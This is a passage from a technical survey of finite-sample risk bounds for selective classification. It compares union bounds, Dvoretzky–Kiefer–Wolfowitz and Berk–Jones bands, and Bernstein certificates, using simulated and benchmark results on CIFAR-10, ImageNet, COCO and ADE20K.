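3. That path depends only on how many calibration scores lie above the crossing point, and it contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ thresholds.
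4. Given that number, the cases above the crossing point have an error rate of α, and each case below it is wrong with probability at least α. At an unsafe threshold on the path, errors therefore tend to be at least as numerous as in a binomial sample with rate α, and the chance of a false pass is at most δ/⌈log₂ n⌉.

The failure probabilities of the steps add up to at most δ. This supports the claim that a threshold passed by SGR is within the budget, but not the paper's stronger theorem that the bounds at all visited thresholds hold at once. The argument also fails if the risk rises again at strict thresholds, as Phi-2's did in Phalod's experiment. Dividing δ by n removes the need to assume that the risk doesn't rise again, and it loosens the bound only slightly when the sample is large. In the CIFAR-10 example with the 1% budget, it raises the recalculated bound from about 1.5% to about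 1.8%.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, uses the name SGR for a procedure with no binary search. This version divides δ over every threshold on a preset list, which closes the gap in the proof. But it uses a normal approximation instead of the exact bound, so its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. With a risk budget of 25%, it kept about half of the cases.

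### Zhou and Wang's audit

Two of the NIPS reviewers asked for a comparison with choosing the threshold from the raw error rate, without the bound. One of them expected little overfitting with 5,000 cases. Zhou and Wang (2026) made this comparison with much smaller samples in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*.

They tested four rules. Each picks, from the observed calibration scores, the threshold with the most coverage whose risk figure is within budget. The naive rule uses the raw error rate. The other three use an upper bound at level δ/n, from Hoeffding's inequality, the exact binomial formula or a betting method, which rejects a candidate risk once a series of bets against it has won enough. In each run of the main simulation, they drew 200 calibration cases and 5,000 test cases. They did 100 runs per setting, with δ at 10%. They varied the overall error rate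 and drew the scores from two overlapping normal distributions, one for errors and one for correct cases. The table gives the average coverage and the share of runs in which the naive rule's test error rate exceeded the budget.

| Overall error rate | Budget | Hoeffding | Betting | Exact | Naive | Naive runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 84.7% | 49% |
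| 10% | 10% | 0% | 49.4% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 76.2% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40.1% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 59.0% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 83.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 45.4% | 54% |

The naive rule exceeded a 5% budget in 49% to 73% of runs. High failure rates are expected because the rule loosens the threshold until the observed error rate reaches the limit, leaving no margin. These rates do not measure the harm from scanning pointwise bounds, which include a margin. That scan failed in 9.7% of samples in the useless-score example with five thresholds.

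The three rules with bounds never exceeded the budget in 2,700 runs, although the guarantee allows this in up to 10% of runs, but their coverage was lower as a result. At a budget of 5%, the exact bound at δ/200 needs 149 error-free cases, which are hard to find among 200 when the score is only moderately good. Hoeffding's inequality needs 1,520. At a budget of 10%, the exact bound needs 73 and Hoeffding's inequality needs 380. With only 200 cases, Hoeffding's inequality could not have certified even a perfect detector at either budget.

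Zhou and Wang repeated the test on real detectors, splitting the data at random into calibration and test halves. For a detector of AI-generated images, the naive rule exceeded the budget in 34% to 52% of splits. The exact bound certified 10.3% coverage at a budget of 20%, and 72.0% at 40%. For weaker detectors that identify faulty machines by their sound, the naive rule exceeded the budget in 20% to 68% of splits, while the rules with bounds certified almost nothing at budgets up to 20%. Across both tasks, the rules with bounds exceeded the budget in at most 2% of splits in any setting.

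### One correction for 315 rules

A union bound can also cover a choice between confidence scores. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared five scores for one CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. Each score had 21 thresholds, fixed on a separate set of images, and Gogulapati evaluated them on calibration samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. That makes 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules, each with an exact bound at 0.05/315. Using two risk budgets, 5% and 10%, required no further correction because the bounds do not depend on the budget.

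The best scores used only the classifier's output probabilities. One of them, the entropy of those probabilities, gave these results at a budget of 5%.

| Calibration images | Certified rule's test coverage | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 80.6% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 2.05% |

Certifying a 5% risk in this family takes at least 171 error-free cases. With 250 images, the entropy rule kept 178 with no errors and passed with a bound of 4.80%. At that sample size, no threshold passed for either of the two scores that used the distance between images in the network's internal representation. One of these scores combined the distance with the two best signals, but even with 1,000 images it gave less coverage than entropy alone.

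The test error rates are low partly because the correction makes the bounds more conservative. With 1,000 images, the entropy rule made 15 errors on 846 kept calibration cases, which gave a bound of 4.03%. A single preset rule with the same counts would have a bound of about 2.7%. Part of the correction accounts for comparing sample sizes, which an operator with one calibration sample would not do. That operator would correct for 105 rules and need 150 error-free cases instead of 171. All the results come from one training run on one dataset.

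### When deployment groups differ from calibration groups

A union bound protects against the operator's choice of threshold but not against a change in the cases. Zhou and Wang tested this with six simulated groups that differed in their error rates and score distributions. They either mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test data, or calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The exact and betting rules exceeded the budget in at most 1% of runs with mixed groups, but in 9% to 30% with separate groups, although δ was still 10%. At a budget of 10%, the exact rule's share of runs over budget rose from 0% to 27% (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%). Its average coverage, the share of cases kept, was 64% with mixed groups and 62% with separate groups, so an operator watching coverage would have had little warning.

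The effect was smaller for the image detector. When the test set contained images from generators absent from calibration, the exact rule exceeded a 20% budget in 6% of runs, compared with none under random splits. In a larger set of 100 runs, the rule exceeded the budget every time the test set included all three of the hardest generators, in 21% of runs with two of them, and never with one or none. For the machine sounds, one machine type, the valve, accounted for essentially all the failures.

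Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each calibration group, with δ divided among the groups, and deploying the strictest. In the simulation, this cut the exact rule's failures to between 0% and 7%, but at a budget of 10% its coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Each group has few calibration cases, and the hardest group determines the threshold for all of them. Even then, the guarantee does not cover a new group that is harder still.

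## Bands over every threshold at once from distribution functions

A union bound needs a wider margin for each threshold added to its list, and it does not directly cover the thresholds between them. The band in this section covers every possible threshold, and its margin depends only on n and δ. It follows from an inequality about distribution functions. The distribution function of a random quantity X is F(t) = P(X ≤ t), and its estimate F̂(t) is the share of n observations at or below t.

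### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality

For n independent draws and any margin ε > 0, the inequality has a one-sided and a two-sided form:

- P( F̂(t) − F(t) > ε for some t ) ≤ exp(−2nε²);
- P( |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The one-sided form also holds with F and F̂ swapped. Setting the right-hand sides equal to δ gives a one-sided margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and a two-sided margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, these are 3.87 and 4.29 percentage points.

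Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2 in the two-sided form. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, call this constant sharp for continuous distributions. Massart's one-sided result holds for failure probabilities up to 50%, which is all a user needs. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, removed that restriction.

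For a continuous distribution, the inequality's bound on the failure probability is close to the exact value. With 100 observations and a margin of 12 points, *Crossing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Boundary* (2025) gives an exact one-sided failure probability of 5.17%, and the inequality gives 5.61%. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses bands on distribution functions to construct bands for tuning curves, which plot a model's best score against the number of settings tried. It notes that exact bands based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are tighter in finite samples. With 1,000 cases, though, the exact calculation would narrow the margin by less than 0.02 points.

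### Why the number of thresholds does not appear

If there are no ties, we can replace each case's score with its population rank, the share of the population that scores at or below it. These ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model or score. This keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't change the largest gap between F̂ and F. The distribution of that gap therefore depends only on n. Ties only remove places where a gap could occur, so they cannot make the largest gap bigger.

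That explains why one margin works for every score, but not why the margin is so small. Reeve's proof explains this with a quantity that behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Applied to coverage, it starts with a threshold so low that the model keeps all n cases, and then raises it. Let m(τ) be the number of calibration cases still kept at τ. For a fixed λ > 0, define

M(τ) = (1 + λ/φ(τ))^m(τ) / (1 + λ)^n.

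1. At the start, φ = 1 and m = n, so M = 1.
2. When the threshold rises from τ to τ′, each kept case stays in the kept set with probability φ(τ′)/φ(τ), independently of the others. A short binomial calculation shows that the expected value of M after the rise equals its value before.
3. M becomes large when the sample keeps too many cases for the true coverage, so that m/n is well above φ.
4. A gambler who starts a fair game with a fortune of 1 and cannot go into debt has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, however many rounds there are. This is Doob's maximal inequality.
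5. For a suitable λ, if M stays below 1/δ at every threshold, then m/n − φ never exceeds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The number of rounds has no effect in step 4, and so the number of thresholds has none on the margin.

The one-sided margin is the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single share estimated from n cases, but Hoeffding's bound is wider than a single threshold needs. At 50% coverage, the estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 1.58 points, and it is too high by more than the 3.87-point margin in only about 0.7% of samples. A pointwise margin of about 2.6 points would be enough for δ = 5%, so covering every threshold makes the margin about one and a half times as wide at that point.

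The inequality applies to a single threshold on a single score. It doesn't cover the pairs of thresholds that Badshah and colleagues search, because the cases their judge accepts are not the upper tail of one score.

### Selective risk as a ratio of two tails

Coverage, φ(τ) = P(S ≥ τ), is the upper tail of the score distribution, so the inequality applies to it directly. The joint error rate also depends on whether the answer is wrong, but a change of score turns it into a tail too. Let S* equal S if the answer is wrong and minus infinity if it is correct. A correct case then never reaches any threshold, so

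J(τ) = P(S* ≥ τ).

Any number below the lowest possible score would work in place of minus infinity. The n values of S* are independent draws from one distribution, as the inequality requires.

The band on selective risk follows in four steps.

1. Give half of δ to each tail, so that ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).
2. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, J(τ) ≤ k/n + ε at every threshold.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, φ(τ) ≥ m/n − ε at every threshold.
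4. With probability at least 1 − δ, both statements hold, and then at every threshold where m/n > ε,

R(τ) ≤ U(τ) = (k/n + ε) / (m/n − ε).

The bound is 1 where m/n ≤ ε or where the formula exceeds 1. The thresholds can be observed scores or any values between them, without the adjustments that a union bound required.

In the running example, ε is 0.043. The last column of the table assumes the operator knows the true coverages from a large unlabelled batch, so all of δ goes to the joint error rate and its margin falls to 0.039. A threshold at 100% coverage keeps every case by definition, so its denominator is 1 in both columns.

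| Coverage | Estimated selective risk | Band, coverage estimated | Band, coverage known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 13.7% | 11.2% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 8.0% | 12.3% | 11.9% |

Neither version certifies any threshold at a budget of 5%. Exact binomial bounds are tighter even with a union bound over 1,000 thresholds, and they gave 5.72% at 60% coverage. If coverage is estimated and the error rates stay the same, certifying the 60% threshold would take about 7,900 calibration cases. The 20% threshold would take about 25,000, and the 80% threshold, where the estimated error rate is already close to the budget, would take about 127,000.

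Giving more of δ to the joint error rate (the numerator) than to coverage (the denominator) can tighten the bound on R, because the bound multiplies an error in the denominator by a number well below 1. Compared with an even split, giving 4.5% to the joint error rate and 0.5% to coverage lowers the bound from 10.2% to 9.7% at 60% coverage and from 28.0% to 27.2% at 20% coverage. The operator has to fix the split before seeing the labels.

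*LOCUS* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for models that predict numbers. An error is a loss above a tolerance that the user sets. The score is an estimated upper limit on the loss, so the model keeps cases with low scores. The paper splits δ in half and applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to coverage. For the numerator, it uses a more general theory based on the number of ways a threshold can divide the sample. A threshold can divide N cases in at most N + 1 ways, and the margin depends on the logarithm of 2(N + 1).

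That makes a large difference. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, their margin for the joint error rate is 22 points, and the bound at 60% coverage in the running example would be about 42%. Barreto and colleagues say that more refined techniques would remove the logarithm, up to constants, and that they kept the looser form for simplicity. Changing the score of the correct cases also removes the logarithm, needs no further theory and keeps Massart's constant. In their setting, where low scores are good, those cases would get a score of plus infinity.

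### Why the band widens at low coverage

The margin ε is the same at every threshold, but the ratio divides it by the coverage. At 100% coverage, a margin of 4.3 points on the joint error rate is also 4.3 points on selective risk. At 20% coverage, the same margin becomes 0.043/0.157, or 27 points, on selective risk. The one error observed at that coverage adds less than one point.

Some widening is unavoidable because a smaller kept set contains less information. Abdaljalil and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the m kept cases alone, which gives a margin proportional to 1/√m. This is why they focus their evaluation on moderate coverage. The ratio's margin grows faster, in proportion to 1/φ. When coverage is known, the ratio's margin equals Hoeffding's pointwise margin on selective risk divided by √φ. The two margins are equal at full coverage, but at 20% coverage the ratio's margin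 is 2.2 times as wide.

Like Hoeffding's margin, the constant margin has to allow for shares near 50%, although J can never exceed the model's overall error rate, which is about 8% in the example. The standard deviation of k/n is about 0.86 points at full coverage, where J is 8%, and 0.1 points at 20% coverage, where J is 0.1%. A margin of 4.3 points is therefore 5 standard deviations in the first case and 43 in the second.

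Even if the model made no errors on the 1,000 calibration cases, the band would certify a 5% budget only at thresholds with an estimated coverage above 90%.

The ratio still does slightly better than Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound. With the 200 cases of Zhou and Wang's main simulation and a budget of 10%, the ratio can certify a perfect detector, though only at coverages above about 95%, while Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound cannot certify one at all. At a budget of 5%, neither method can certify a perfect detector at any coverage.

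One way to shrink the margin is to use the fact that J is small. Reeve proves a local version of the inequality, in which the margin depends on the most variable share within a chosen range of thresholds instead of on the worst case of 50%. The operator doesn't know the overall error rate, but can bound it. Suppose they divide δ into three equal parts:

1. With the first part, an exact bound shows that the overall error rate is at most 10.0%, so J is at most 10.0% everywhere.
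2. With the second, the local inequality gives a margin of 2.6 points for J at all thresholds, down from 4.3.
3. With the third, the original inequality gives a margin of 4.5 points for coverage.

The bounds at 20, 40, 60 and 80% coverage fall to 17.5%, 9.0%, 7.2% and 8.2%. All four still exceed the 5% budget, because the margin for J is sized for the loosest threshold and applied unchanged to the strictest. Berk–Jones and Dümbgen–Wellner bands let the margin vary with the threshold.

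Keeping the denominator from becoming too small also helps. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which concerns models whose data change after deployment, divides an upper bound on the loss from accepted cases by a lower bound on the acceptance rate, or by a preset minimum coverage if that is larger. Using the preset minimum is valid only if the true coverage is at least that high. If the operator in the running example knew that the strictest threshold kept at least 20% of cases, they could divide by 0.2 instead of 0.157, and the bound would fall from 28% to 22%.

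### From thresholds to the plotted curve

Each bound so far applies to a particular threshold, but a risk-coverage plot has coverage on its horizontal axis, and a threshold's true coverage is also uncertain. The threshold that keeps 80% of the calibration sample might keep 77% or 83% of the population. An operator who deploys that threshold still has the guarantee, because U(τ) applies whatever the true coverage is. But the uncertainty matters when comparing two models at equal coverage, or when working out the risk if people can review exactly a fifth of the cases.

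The two statements behind the band are enough to bound the risk at the threshold whose true coverage is c, even though that threshold is unknown. Ĵ(c) denotes the observed joint error rate when the model keeps a share c of the calibration sample.

1. True coverage is at least the sample coverage minus ε, so this unknown threshold has a sample coverage of at most c + ε.
2. The observed joint error rate cannot fall as more cases are kept. At the unknown threshold it is therefore at most Ĵ(c + ε).
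3. The true joint error rate there is at most Ĵ(c + ε) + ε. Dividing by the true coverage, which is c by definition, gives

risk at true coverage c ≤ [Ĵ(c + ε) + ε] / c.

This holds for every attainable coverage at once without using any more of δ. If c + ε exceeds 1, the observed error rate at full coverage replaces Ĵ(c + ε).

To compute this bound in the running example, assume that the errors are evenly spread between neighbouring thresholds.

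| Coverage | Bound for the threshold with this sample coverage | Bound for the curve at this true coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.0% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| 60% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

The curve bound is lower at strict thresholds because it divides by c without subtracting a margin. It is higher at 80% because errors are dense just beyond that point, and the unknown threshold might include some of them. Plotting the threshold bounds against sample coverage, the obvious way to draw the band, would therefore put the line too low at 80% to bound the true curve.

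Researchers have also drawn bands around a similar curve, the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a classifier detects against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. In *ROC Confidence Bands*, Macskassy, Provost and Rosset introduced three methods from medicine to machine learning and tested whether the bands contained the whole curve, starting with synthetic data for which they knew the true curve. Each axis of an ROC plot is the tail of a single score distribution, one for positive cases and one for negative cases. A band for each distribution is therefore enough, and no small denominator inflates the margin.

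### Choosing a prediction set's error level afterwards

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla derive their guarantee for prediction sets at all levels at once from a band on a distribution function. In conformal prediction, each possible answer to a case gets a score for how poorly it fits, and the prediction set contains every answer with a score up to some cut-off q. The set misses the right answer when that answer's score is above q, so if F is the distribution function of the right answers' scores, the miss rate is 1 − F(q).

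The calibration sample provides n right answers and their scores, and so an estimate F̂. A one-sided band on F bounds the miss rate at every cut-off at once:

1 − F(q) ≤ 1 − F̂(q) + ε for every q, with probability at least 1 − δ.

An analyst who wants sets that contain the right answer 80% of the time picks a cut-off q where F̂(q) is at least 80% plus ε. If the analyst later switches to 70%, the guarantee relies on the same event, that F̂ is nowhere more than ε above F.

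With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%, ε is 3.87 percentage points. The table shows the share of the calibration cases' right answers that must fall within the cut-off, alongside the share required by an exact binomial calculation for a level fixed in advance.

| Share of future sets that must contain the right answer | Level fixed in advance | Level chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
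| 95% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

The penalty for free choice is 1.7 points at 80% and 2.7 points at 95%. It is larger at 95% because the constant margin is again too wide where the estimate varies little. Above about 96%, the band can guarantee only the set that contains every possible answer.

The operator can also choose the threshold later when bounding selective risk, but the margin is larger. A miss rate is a single tail probability, so the analyst needs only one band and adds the same 3.87 points at every level. Selective risk is a ratio of two tail probabilities, so the operator needs two bands and has to divide δ between them, and the margin grows as coverage falls.

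Raising q can only lower the miss rate, so the analyst can choose a target miss rate and read off the smallest cut-off that achieves it. Because selective risk is a ratio, its bound U(τ) can rise and fall as τ increases, so the thresholds with U(τ) ≤ α may form several separate intervals.

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's guarantee and the band on selective risk both assume independent draws from one population. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends the guarantee over all levels to deployments where the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and answers has not, by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. Existing Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz-type inequalities for weighted samples contain an unknown constant, so they cannot be used to compute a margin. The paper instead uses the data to estimate the distribution of the largest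 gap over the levels. This gives a narrower margin than a union bound because the gaps at nearby levels are highly correlated, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. A version for selective risk would have to weight the cases in both tails, and the strictest thresholds would be the hardest to cover because few cases remain there.

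## Bands whose width follows the noise

A rate p estimated from n cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so an equal-width band has the most excess width where errors are rare. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla quantify this for prediction sets. With δ = 10%, the equal-width band's chance of failing is at most 5% at a miss rate of 50%, and at most one in seven million at a miss rate of 5%.

The obvious repair is to divide each gap between the sample and the population by its own standard deviation and build the band from the largest standardised gap. Anderson and Darling proposed such a statistic in 1952. It behaves badly at the ends of the distribution, where counts are tiny and far from normally distributed. Suppose a sample has on average 0.01 cases beyond some extreme threshold. One sample in a hundred will still have a case there, which puts its count about ten standard deviations above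 the mean. The largest standardised gap then comes from the extreme ends, and the band has to widen everywhere to allow for them.

### The Berk–Jones band

Berk and Jones measured the gap differently in 1979, and Owen turned their test into a confidence band in 1995. For an observed share a and a possible true share b, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

K(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

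Multiplied by n, this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed count if the true share is a, divided by its probability if the true share is b. When the logarithm is 3, the observed count is about 20 times as likely under a as under b. Unlike a standardised gap, this measure accounts for how lopsided the distribution of small counts is.

The band takes three steps.

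1. Simulate many samples of n uniform random numbers. In each one, find the largest value of n·K between the sample share and the true share over all thresholds.
2. Take the value κ that only a share δ of the simulated samples exceed.
3. At each threshold, with observed share a, keep every b for which n·K(a, b) ≤ κ.

Uniform numbers are enough and ties are harmless, for the same reasons as with the equal-width band. An operator who needs only a one-sided bound can count just the gaps in that direction, which lowers κ.

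With 1,000 cases and a one-sided failure probability of 2.5%, κ is about 5.8. If no case in the sample has some property, the upper limit on the true share is 0.58% with the Berk–Jones band and 4.3% with the equal-width band. The Berk–Jones band is wider near 50%, where its margin is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the equal-width band. The two bands are about equally wide where the share is near 20% or 80%.

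Larger samples do not remove this loss in the centre. According to Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, the Berk–Jones width shrinks in proportion to (log log n)/n at the very ends of the distribution, much faster than the 1/√n of the equal-width band. In the centre it shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), slightly slower than 1/√n.

### The Dümbgen–Wellner correction

The extra factor comes from the tails. Moving from a share of 10% to 1%, and then to 0.1%, adds comparisons that depend on fewer cases and are only weakly related to the earlier ones. A larger sample reaches further into the tails, which creates more chances for a large gap, so κ has to grow. The Berk–Jones band uses this larger κ in the centre too.

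Dümbgen and Wellner subtract an allowance from n·K before taking the maximum, so that the tails pay for their own extra chances. At a share t, the allowance is C(t) + ν·D(t), where

C(t) = ln ln( e / (4t(1 − t)) ) and D(t) = ln(1 + C(t)²).

The constant ν must exceed 3/4, and Sarkar and Kuchibhotla use 3/2. The allowance is then 0 at a share of 50%, 1.3 at 10%, 3.1 at 1% and 4.1 at 0.1%. If the observed and candidate shares differ, the formula uses the smallest allowance at any share between them. The critical value again comes from simulation, but it now converges as n grows. The width therefore shrinks at the full 1/√n rate in the centre and still at about (log log n)/n at the ends.

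The corrected band is narrower than the plain Berk–Jones band in the centre but wider in the tails. It cannot be narrower everywhere, because both bands have the same failure probability. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla prefer the corrected band to the equal-width band for prediction sets, since analysts usually want low miss rates. But the joint error rate of a good classifier stays in the tail, so the plain Berk–Jones band may suit it better. The correction does help with coverage, which passes through the centre.

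### Bounding selective risk with either band

Both bands apply to any distribution function, so either can replace the equal-width band in the ratio from the previous section, with δ again split evenly between the joint error rate J and coverage.

At 60% coverage in the running example, the observed joint error rate is 1.4%. The Berk–Jones band gives an upper limit of 3.06% for the joint error rate and a lower limit of 54.7% for coverage, so selective risk is at most 5.6%. The third column of the table below gives the results at the other thresholds. The fourth column assumes that the operator knows the true coverages from a large unlabelled batch. All of δ then goes to J, and κ falls to about 5.1.

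| Coverage | Equal-width band | Berk–Jones, coverage estimated | Berk–Jones, coverage known | Exact bounds, 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 13.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |

The improvement is largest at strict thresholds, where the equal-width band was almost useless. The Berk–Jones band is also tighter than a union bound over 1,000 thresholds in every row, and it covers all the thresholds in between. It is not tighter than bounds for a short list of preset thresholds. With 20 preset thresholds, the exact bound at 60% coverage was 4.64%.

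Unlabelled cases help a lot here. Three thresholds meet a 5% budget when coverage is known, but none do when it is estimated.

The two bands that each use half of δ can be of different kinds. At 60% coverage, combining a Berk–Jones bound on J with an equal-width bound on coverage gives a bound of 5.5% instead of 5.6%, because the equal-width band is narrower for shares near the middle. The operator has to choose the combination before seeing the labels.

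### Testing a budget without a ratio

Part of the remaining looseness comes from bounding the numerator and denominator separately, as if both could be at their worst at once. If the budget α is fixed, the operator can avoid this by testing the condition J ≤ α·φ from the first section directly. Give each case the value

Z = kept × (loss − α),

where kept is 1 or 0 and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mean of Z is J − α·φ, so selective risk is at most α exactly when this one average is at most zero. The loss can also be any number between 0 and 1, such as the share of pixels that a model labels wrongly, and then the binomial bounds no longer apply.

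Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, build a certificate on this device. They use an empirical Bernstein inequality, published by Maurer and Pontil in 2009, whose margin depends on the observed variance. Write K for the number of candidate settings and V for the sample variance of Z. The upper bound on the mean of Z is

Z̄ + √(2·V·L/n) + 7·L/(3(n − 1)), with L = ln(64K/δ).

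The procedure has four steps.

1. Use separate data to fix the candidates, the budget α, a minimum coverage π and the failure probability δ.
2. For each candidate, compute the upper bound on the mean of Z and an exact binomial lower bound on coverage.
3. Certify the candidate if the first bound is at most 0 and the second is at least π.
4. Deploy the certified candidate with the highest lower bound on utility, which rewards useful answers and charges for deferrals.

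The number 64 in L comes from guaranteeing risk, coverage and utility together, and is partly due to conservative bookkeeping. The guarantee also depends on the first step. In an adversarial test where information from the certification data leaked into the setup, the certificate failed in 24.8% of 1,000 trials, although δ was 10%.

With this certificate, the operator can choose any certified candidate afterwards, but a new budget changes Z and requires a new guarantee, which the earlier bands did not.

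It is also a poor choice for plain right-or-wrong answers. With five thresholds in the running example, the mean of Z at 60% coverage is −0.016 and the two margin terms are 0.016 and 0.020, so the threshold fails. If coverage is known, this amounts to a bound of 8.3% on selective risk, compared with 4.20% from exact binomial bounds over the same five thresholds. An operator who wants only the risk guarantee could replace 64K with 2K, but the bound would still be 6.4%. At the observed error rates, the full certificate would need about 2,950 calibration cases to pass the 60% threshold.

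### From 1/π to 1/√π

Yu and Liu's main theoretical gain is at low coverage. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Z, so its margin on the mean of Z is proportional to 1/√n whatever the coverage. Dividing by the minimum coverage π to get selective risk makes the margin proportional to 1/(π√n).

Z is zero for every deferred case, so its variance is at most about φ. The main term of the Bernstein margin is therefore proportional to √(φ/n), and dividing by φ leaves 1/√(φn). This is largest at the minimum coverage, φ = π, where it equals 1/√(πn). If the minimum coverage is 1%, the penalty for low coverage falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. The last term of the margin is still proportional to 1/(πn) after the division, so the band narrows this much only when the sample is large.

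The comparison is with one construction. Hoeffding's inequality applied only to the kept cases, as in the first table of bounds, already has a margin proportional to 1/√(φn). Yu and Liu say they have not shown that 1/√π is the best possible rate for all methods.

Their theorem also guarantees that a candidate will pass if its true risk is below the budget by a worst-case margin, but no candidate can meet that condition at the settings of their main experiments. On ImageNet the margin is about 0.87 and the budget is 0.05, so a candidate would need a negative error rate. The actual gains come from the observed variance being far below the worst case.

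### Results on ImageNet, COCO and ADE20K

Yu and Liu tested three image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using 33,000 certification images. Each of the 35 candidates combined a threshold for keeping an image with a setting for how cautious the answer should be. The budget and δ were both 5%, and the minimum coverage was 1%. The table gives each method's largest certified coverage (median over 20 splits) and the number of candidates it certified. "Hoeffding, fixed π" divides by the 1% minimum, and "Hoeffding, estimated" divides by a lower bound on each candidate's own coverage.

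| Classifier | Yu and Liu | Hoeffding, fixed π | Hoeffding, estimated | Candidates certified, Yu and Liu | Candidates certified, Hoeffding, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.5% | 0% | 27.5% | 21 | 7 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.5% | 0% | 80.5% | 33 | 27 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.9% | 0% | 82.9% | 33 | 27 |

The first Hoeffding version was bound to fail because its margin at 1% coverage is about 1.05, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Compared with the second version, Yu and Liu's certificate does not increase the largest certified coverage, but at stricter thresholds it accepts candidates that Hoeffding's inequality rejects. Its margins were typically about a tenth as wide as Hoeffding's.

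A simpler Bernstein bound, applied to the kept cases alone with δ/K for each candidate, had even smaller margins, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. Dividing δ by K makes this bound valid after a free choice from a preset list, although Yu and Liu list it as lacking that validity. It does not provide the guarantee on coverage and utility. A betting bound was also tighter for most candidates on the two stronger classifiers, but looser for most low-coverage candidates on ResNet-50.

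The clearest gain was on COCO, where the task was to assign each pixel of a photograph to an object or background class. The loss was the share of pixels misclassified. With 4,000 certification images, 15 candidates, and α, π and δ all at 10%, the certificate passed at least one candidate in 29 of 30 splits. The median certified coverage was 22.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing in any split. With a different confidence score, the gain was 15.9 points.

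On ADE20K, another pixel-labelling benchmark, Hoeffding's inequality beat the Bernstein bound by 4.3 percentage points for one model and 10.7 for another. This test had only 1,500 certification images, so at the 10% minimum coverage the last Bernstein term alone took up 14 of the 20 points allowed. The loss was also now yes or no, depending on whether a measure of overlap with the correct labels fell below 0.3, and a yes-or-no loss has the largest variance possible for a given average. The variance among kept images was 0.087 at one ADE20K threshold, compared with 0.006 at the certified COCO threshold.

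The part of Yu and Liu's proof showing that certified candidates are safe holds at any sample size, because it uses only the Bernstein and binomial bounds. The proof needs a minimum sample size to show that good candidates will pass. For ADE20K that minimum is about 2,700 images, so Yu and Liu treat those results as outside their theorem.

### The Gaussian multiplier bootstrap

The bands so far rely on inequalities or simulations that work for every distribution. Another approach uses the calibration sample to estimate how the errors at different thresholds are correlated. Sesia and Svetnik describe a version called the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, based on work by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato. For right-or-wrong answers, it works as follows.

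1. **Standardise.** At each threshold τ, compute the estimated selective risk R̂(τ) and a deviation dᵢ(τ) for every case i. The deviation is 1 − R̂ for a wrong kept answer, −R̂ for a right one and 0 for a deferred case. The standard error of R̂ is √(R̂(1 − R̂)/m).
2. **Perturb.** Draw one random number ξᵢ from a standard normal distribution for each case, and use it at every threshold. Compute

   G(τ) = Σ ξᵢ·dᵢ(τ) / √( Σ dᵢ(τ)² ).

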